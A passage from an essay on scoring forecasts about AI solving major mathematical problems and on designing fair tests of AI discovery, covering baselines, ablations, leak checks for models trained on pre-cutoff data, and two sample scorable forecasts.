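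Mayland based the 2% forecast on the question's rules, which count a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute's two-year wait hasn't begun for the Riemann proof, so the proof can't count by 2027, and Mayland will score 0.0004 for that date even though the proof appeared a year earlier. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that Clay's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved the day after the Lean community certified the proof. Clay made its decision on the one prize already awarded seven years after the proof was published. Forecasts for 2030 therefore depend on journals and committees as well as on AI.

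A question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, avoids this delay by counting a proof from the day somebody posts it, provided that most mathematicians come to accept it. The question, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, uses Wikipedia's list as of 1 August 2025, which includes the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. But AI must do more than 90% of the work, and nobody knows how much of either result Alpöge contributed. The Jacobian counterexample also works only in three or more dimensions, which could matter because the rules require AI to solve the strongest version or every part of a conjecture.

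The table scores this question both ways. It also includes clearthis and Caracoa's Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, Manifold's market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, and an April 2026 market price that Octagon AI reports for the next Millennium Prize.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 | Brier score |
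|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| OpenAI publishes the first Riemann proof before 2027 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Clay awards the next prize before 2027 | 6% | Almost certainly no | 0.0036 |
| AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 (price in December 2025) | 13% | Disputable | 0.76 if yes, 0.02 if no |
| The same (price in April 2026) | 29% | Disputable | 0.50 if yes, 0.08 if no |
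| Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis within ten years (Litt) | 15% | Yes | 0.72 |

The good scores in the first three rows are weak evidence that anyone understood AI. Traders who gave OpenAI a 5% chance would have scored just as well if nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis for another century.

Forecasts of dates did worse. A Metaculus page from November 2025, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), shows a median date of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, 33 years too late. A second Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires the AI system to get its proof of a Millennium problem into a journal. Its median was December 2033 in January 2025 and two years later, December 2035, by June 2026, so the forecasters became more pessimistic in the months before the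 breakthroughs. Only 21 people had answered the first question and 17 the second, so these medians may not represent a wider view.

A careless resolution rule can reward the wrong ability. Under Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, a model would have met the criteria by reciting a human's proof from memory.

### What a fair test needs

People who have no stake in the result should choose the problems before the test begins. Otherwise a company can try thousands of problems and present the ones it solved as the test. Litt wants mathematicians to record in advance how hard and how interesting each problem is. This would also stop sceptics from deciding afterwards that a solved problem must have been easy.

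The list has to include the exact statement of each problem. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved Erdős Problem 124, which had been open for about 30 years, in six hours. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Aristotle had solved the easy version, which lacks that condition and follows from a known theorem.

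A test also needs a baseline, such as the rate at which people solved entries on Ben Green's list before 2026, so that AI doesn't get credit for ordinary progress. A stronger design would divide a new list at random. AI systems would get a fixed budget for one half, and people would work on both halves as usual. If the AI half then had 20 solutions and the other half had five, chance or a difference in difficulty would be unlikely to explain the gap. The organisers would have to keep AI companies away from the other half, which is hard once a list is public.

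Without a record of every attempt and its cost, readers may be unable to tell a system that solves one problem in ten from one that solves one in a thousand. Litt recalls an OpenAI paper in which an AI system attempted about ten problems from conference proceedings and solved one. That is a modest result, but readers can estimate the success rate because they know how many problems were attempted.

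Specialists should search the literature before and after the test to avoid counting retrieval as discovery. They should check very recent work especially closely, because a model may complete an argument that somebody else has nearly finished. Manifold's rules deal with this by letting the judge treat a proof as a collaboration if it relies heavily on human work less than three months old.

People also need to log the help they give an AI system. Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, did this by labelling every paragraph of a paper as human or AI-written and linking to the prompts and conversations, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. This took a lot of work, and a log can still miss some help. METR points out that even a generic prompt can hide expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model or checking the answer.

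First Proof's organisers plan to reduce their reliance on such logs in the second round, when they want to run every model themselves. In the first round, outsiders who built networks of models solved only one more problem than public models had solved alone, while OpenAI and Google together solved about eight. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the companies may have had better models or better networks, or may have used human help that they didn't disclose. Google said its system had no human help.

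The organisers also plan to pay anonymous reviewers, because the first round showed how hard the proofs are to check. Models may overstate a theorem they cite, or bury a mistake in a tedious calculation. Some of the money will come from AI companies, which makes anonymity more important. The organisers could measure the reviewers' reliability by including proofs with known errors. If reviewers accept 10% of those, they probably accept some of the models' false proofs too.

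The last requirement takes years to test. Litt suggests waiting five years and then counting the new results that use a solution's ideas, to distinguish dead ends from advances that open up a subject. His example of such an advance is the proof of the Kakeya conjecture over finite fields, whose polynomial method became very influential. Counting citations alone would be misleading, since many papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis without making progress on it. The count should include only proofs that need the idea, and it should be compared with the same count for human results from the same year.

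### Removing one mechanism at a time

Even a clear rise in discovery wouldn't show which of the three mechanisms caused it. To find out, researchers can run the same system with one mechanism removed and keep everything else as similar as possible.

A test of parallel copies has to keep the total computation the same. One instance might work on each problem for 1,000 hours, 100 separate instances for ten hours each, and another 100 for ten hours each while sharing what they find. If the single instance solves the most problems, hard problems need long, continuous thought, and adding copies won't produce a sharp change. If the separate instances solve the most, varied attempts matter more. If the sharing instances solve the most, the benefit comes from working together. If all three solve the same number, copies would still be more useful in practice, because they finish in ten hours instead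 of six weeks.

Researchers should also compare 100 copies of one model with 20 copies each of five different models, because copies of the same model might all miss the same idea. Litt came across a problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using a result that other mathematicians had proved only in 2023. He doubts that he would have recognised the need for that result by thinking alone for 100 years, and a hundred copies of him might have missed it too. There is reason to expect different models to differ in what they miss, since in First Proof OpenAI's and Google's models each solved several problems that the other couldn't.

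Removing access to the literature is harder, because switching off web search doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If success falls sharply without search, the system depends on looking things up. If it doesn't, the model may have memorized the relevant results, or the literature may contain nothing useful, as may have happened with the OEIS conjectures. Researchers can separate these explanations by including solved problems whose proofs use one obscure paper, and comparing models trained with and without that paper.

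This test matters because a model may already know an intermediate result that a person would often have to discover, so a problem meant to measure reasoning can measure the model's memory instead. Epoch AI had experts rate its FrontierMath problems for the background, calculation and creativity they required. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or calculation, but its performance did not vary with the creativity rating. Other models showed the same pattern. Either the ratings missed what makes a problem creative for a model, or the models needed less creativity because they knew more.

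To test how much the proof checker matters, researchers can give one group of models feedback from Lean while they work, have another group write ordinary proofs, and ask the same outside reviewers to grade both. If the group with Lean does much better, automated checking drives the gains, and we should expect smaller gains in subjects that have no easy check. If both groups solve the same number of problems, the models can judge their own arguments well enough without a checker, which would be encouraging for theoretical physics. The researchers should also count false claims, because ten correct proofs are much more useful among 12 attempts than among 1,000.

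The mechanisms may also depend on one another. In this invented example, each system tries the same 200 problems with the same total computation.

| Problems solved | Without a proof checker | With a proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 4 | 10 |
| Many instances | 5 | 30 |

The full system finds 25 fewer solutions without the checker and 20 fewer without the extra instances, yet the two together added only 26. The losses add up to more than the gain because running many instances helps mainly when something can pick out the correct answer. Testing all three mechanisms properly requires eight versions of the system, one for each combination of mechanisms.

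Detecting a difference between two versions of an AI system also takes many problems. If their true success rates are 10% and 20%, testing each version on a separate set of about 200 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both on the same problems would require fewer, but ten would nearly always be too few.

### Models trained on the past

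A model trained only on texts from before a known discovery can't have read about it, so researchers can test whether the model finds it independently. Hassabis has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Success would be strong evidence that a model can do frontier work, though the model would already have some of the ideas it needed. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and the geometry he needed for general relativity had existed for decades. Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models are trained on, so the model might be too weak to do any physics.

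Knowledge of the answer can also leak into the test. A scan of an 1890 textbook may include a preface from 1950, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a book. Researchers might use examples written by a modern model to teach the older-data model to hold conversations. A model trained without these leaks can still get help from its prompt. Asking it to describe gravity as curved spacetime supplies most of the idea, and even asking whether anything is wrong with Newton's theory tells it where to look.

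Researchers can check whether text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data by measuring how well the model predicts later texts. If nothing leaked, its predictions of events and vocabulary should get worse the further past the cutoff they fall. Researchers can also check whether the model makes plausible mistakes. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a rival theory of gravity that turned out to be wrong. If a model went straight to Einstein's equations on every run and never proposed anything like Nordström's theory, a leak would be a more likely explanation than exceptional reasoning ability.

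A single discovery, however famous, is a poor sample. Historians could choose 50 discoveries of varying difficulty and mix in ideas that looked just as promising at the time but failed. The model's score would reflect how often it preferred the real discoveries to the failed ideas.

Researchers can run the test more cheaply with modern models, since every model has a training cutoff. They can save a model trained on data up to January 2026, wait for people to make discoveries, and test the model on those discoveries without giving it access to later documents. This approach allows for a strong model and makes misdated sources less of a problem. Talks and drafts can still reveal an idea before its official publication, and First Proof's trouble with an archived web page shows how easily experts overlook such a source.

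Litt's comments suggest testing the opposite skill, by giving a model something new. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, has been developing a new kind of space called a Gestalt. In January 2026 Litt said that models could look up the paper about it but couldn't work with the object over time and develop intuitions about it, as a person can. Mathematicians could give a model a definition they had just invented, let it work for a month, and judge whether it had found good examples, useful theorems and questions worth asking. A model that succeeded would be much closer to building theories than one that only solves the problems people set.

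### Two forecasts we could score

The forecasts below are examples, and another forecaster could keep the rules and change the probabilities.

| | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| List | Every entry on Ben Green's list still open on 31 December 2026 | 20 open questions chosen by physicists without ties to AI companies by 30 June 2027, half of them testable with existing equipment |
| Threshold | At least five entries solved in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, with AI supplying an essential step in at least half | For at least three questions, two independent teams confirm a new numerical prediction that an AI system made public before the measurements |
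| Counting rule | Dates run from public release; one paper counts once, even if it solves several entries | Each result must reach five standard deviations, and the accepted theory must have given a different prediction or none |
| Final date | 31 December 2029, with a further year for checking | 31 December 2031, with no extension |
| Judges | Three mathematicians without ties to AI companies | The physicists who chose the list |
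| Probability | 60% | 10% |
| Scoring | Brier score | Brier score |

The mathematics threshold requires a large and lasting change. At the old rate for Green's list, just under two solutions a year, the chance of at least five solutions in each of the three years is less than one in 10,000. If the rate doubled, the chance would be about 3%, and if it quadrupled, about 64%. A temporary burst in 2027 would fail the test. A system that solved nearly the whole list in the first year would also fail, because too few problems would remain, so any year that begins with fewer than 20 open entries should count as passed.

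The counts in this forecast are too small to distinguish a jump in the yearly number from a lasting rise in its growth rate. The two hardest categories of Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems are a better list for testing the claim that AI changes which problems are solvable. The Decoder reported in August that AI had solved nothing in either category, so even one or two solutions there would be informative.

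The probability for physics is low mainly because experiments are slow. The panel should also draw up a similar list from 2020 and count how many of its questions physicists answered in the following four and a half years. If they answered 10 of 20 without AI, a threshold of three would be too low, and the panel should raise it before the test starts.

Suppose the event forecast for mathematics happens and the one forecast for physics doesn't. The score for mathematics is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, the score for physics is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and the average is 0.085. The next table compares these scores with those of an enthusiast and a sceptic.

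| Probabilities for mathematics and physics | Both come true | Only mathematics | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample forecast: 60% and 10% | 0.485 | 0.085 | 0.185 |
| Enthusiast: 95% and 80% | 0.021 | 0.321 | 0.771 |
| Sceptic: 10% and 2% | 0.885 | 0.405 | 0.005 |

With only two forecasts, a forecaster's score depends heavily on luck, and nobody would get a score for mathematics until 2030. Forecasters could get a fairer test much sooner by also giving a separate probability for each entry on Green's list and each year. That would produce dozens of scores by the end of 2027 and show whether a forecaster knows which problems AI is likely to solve.
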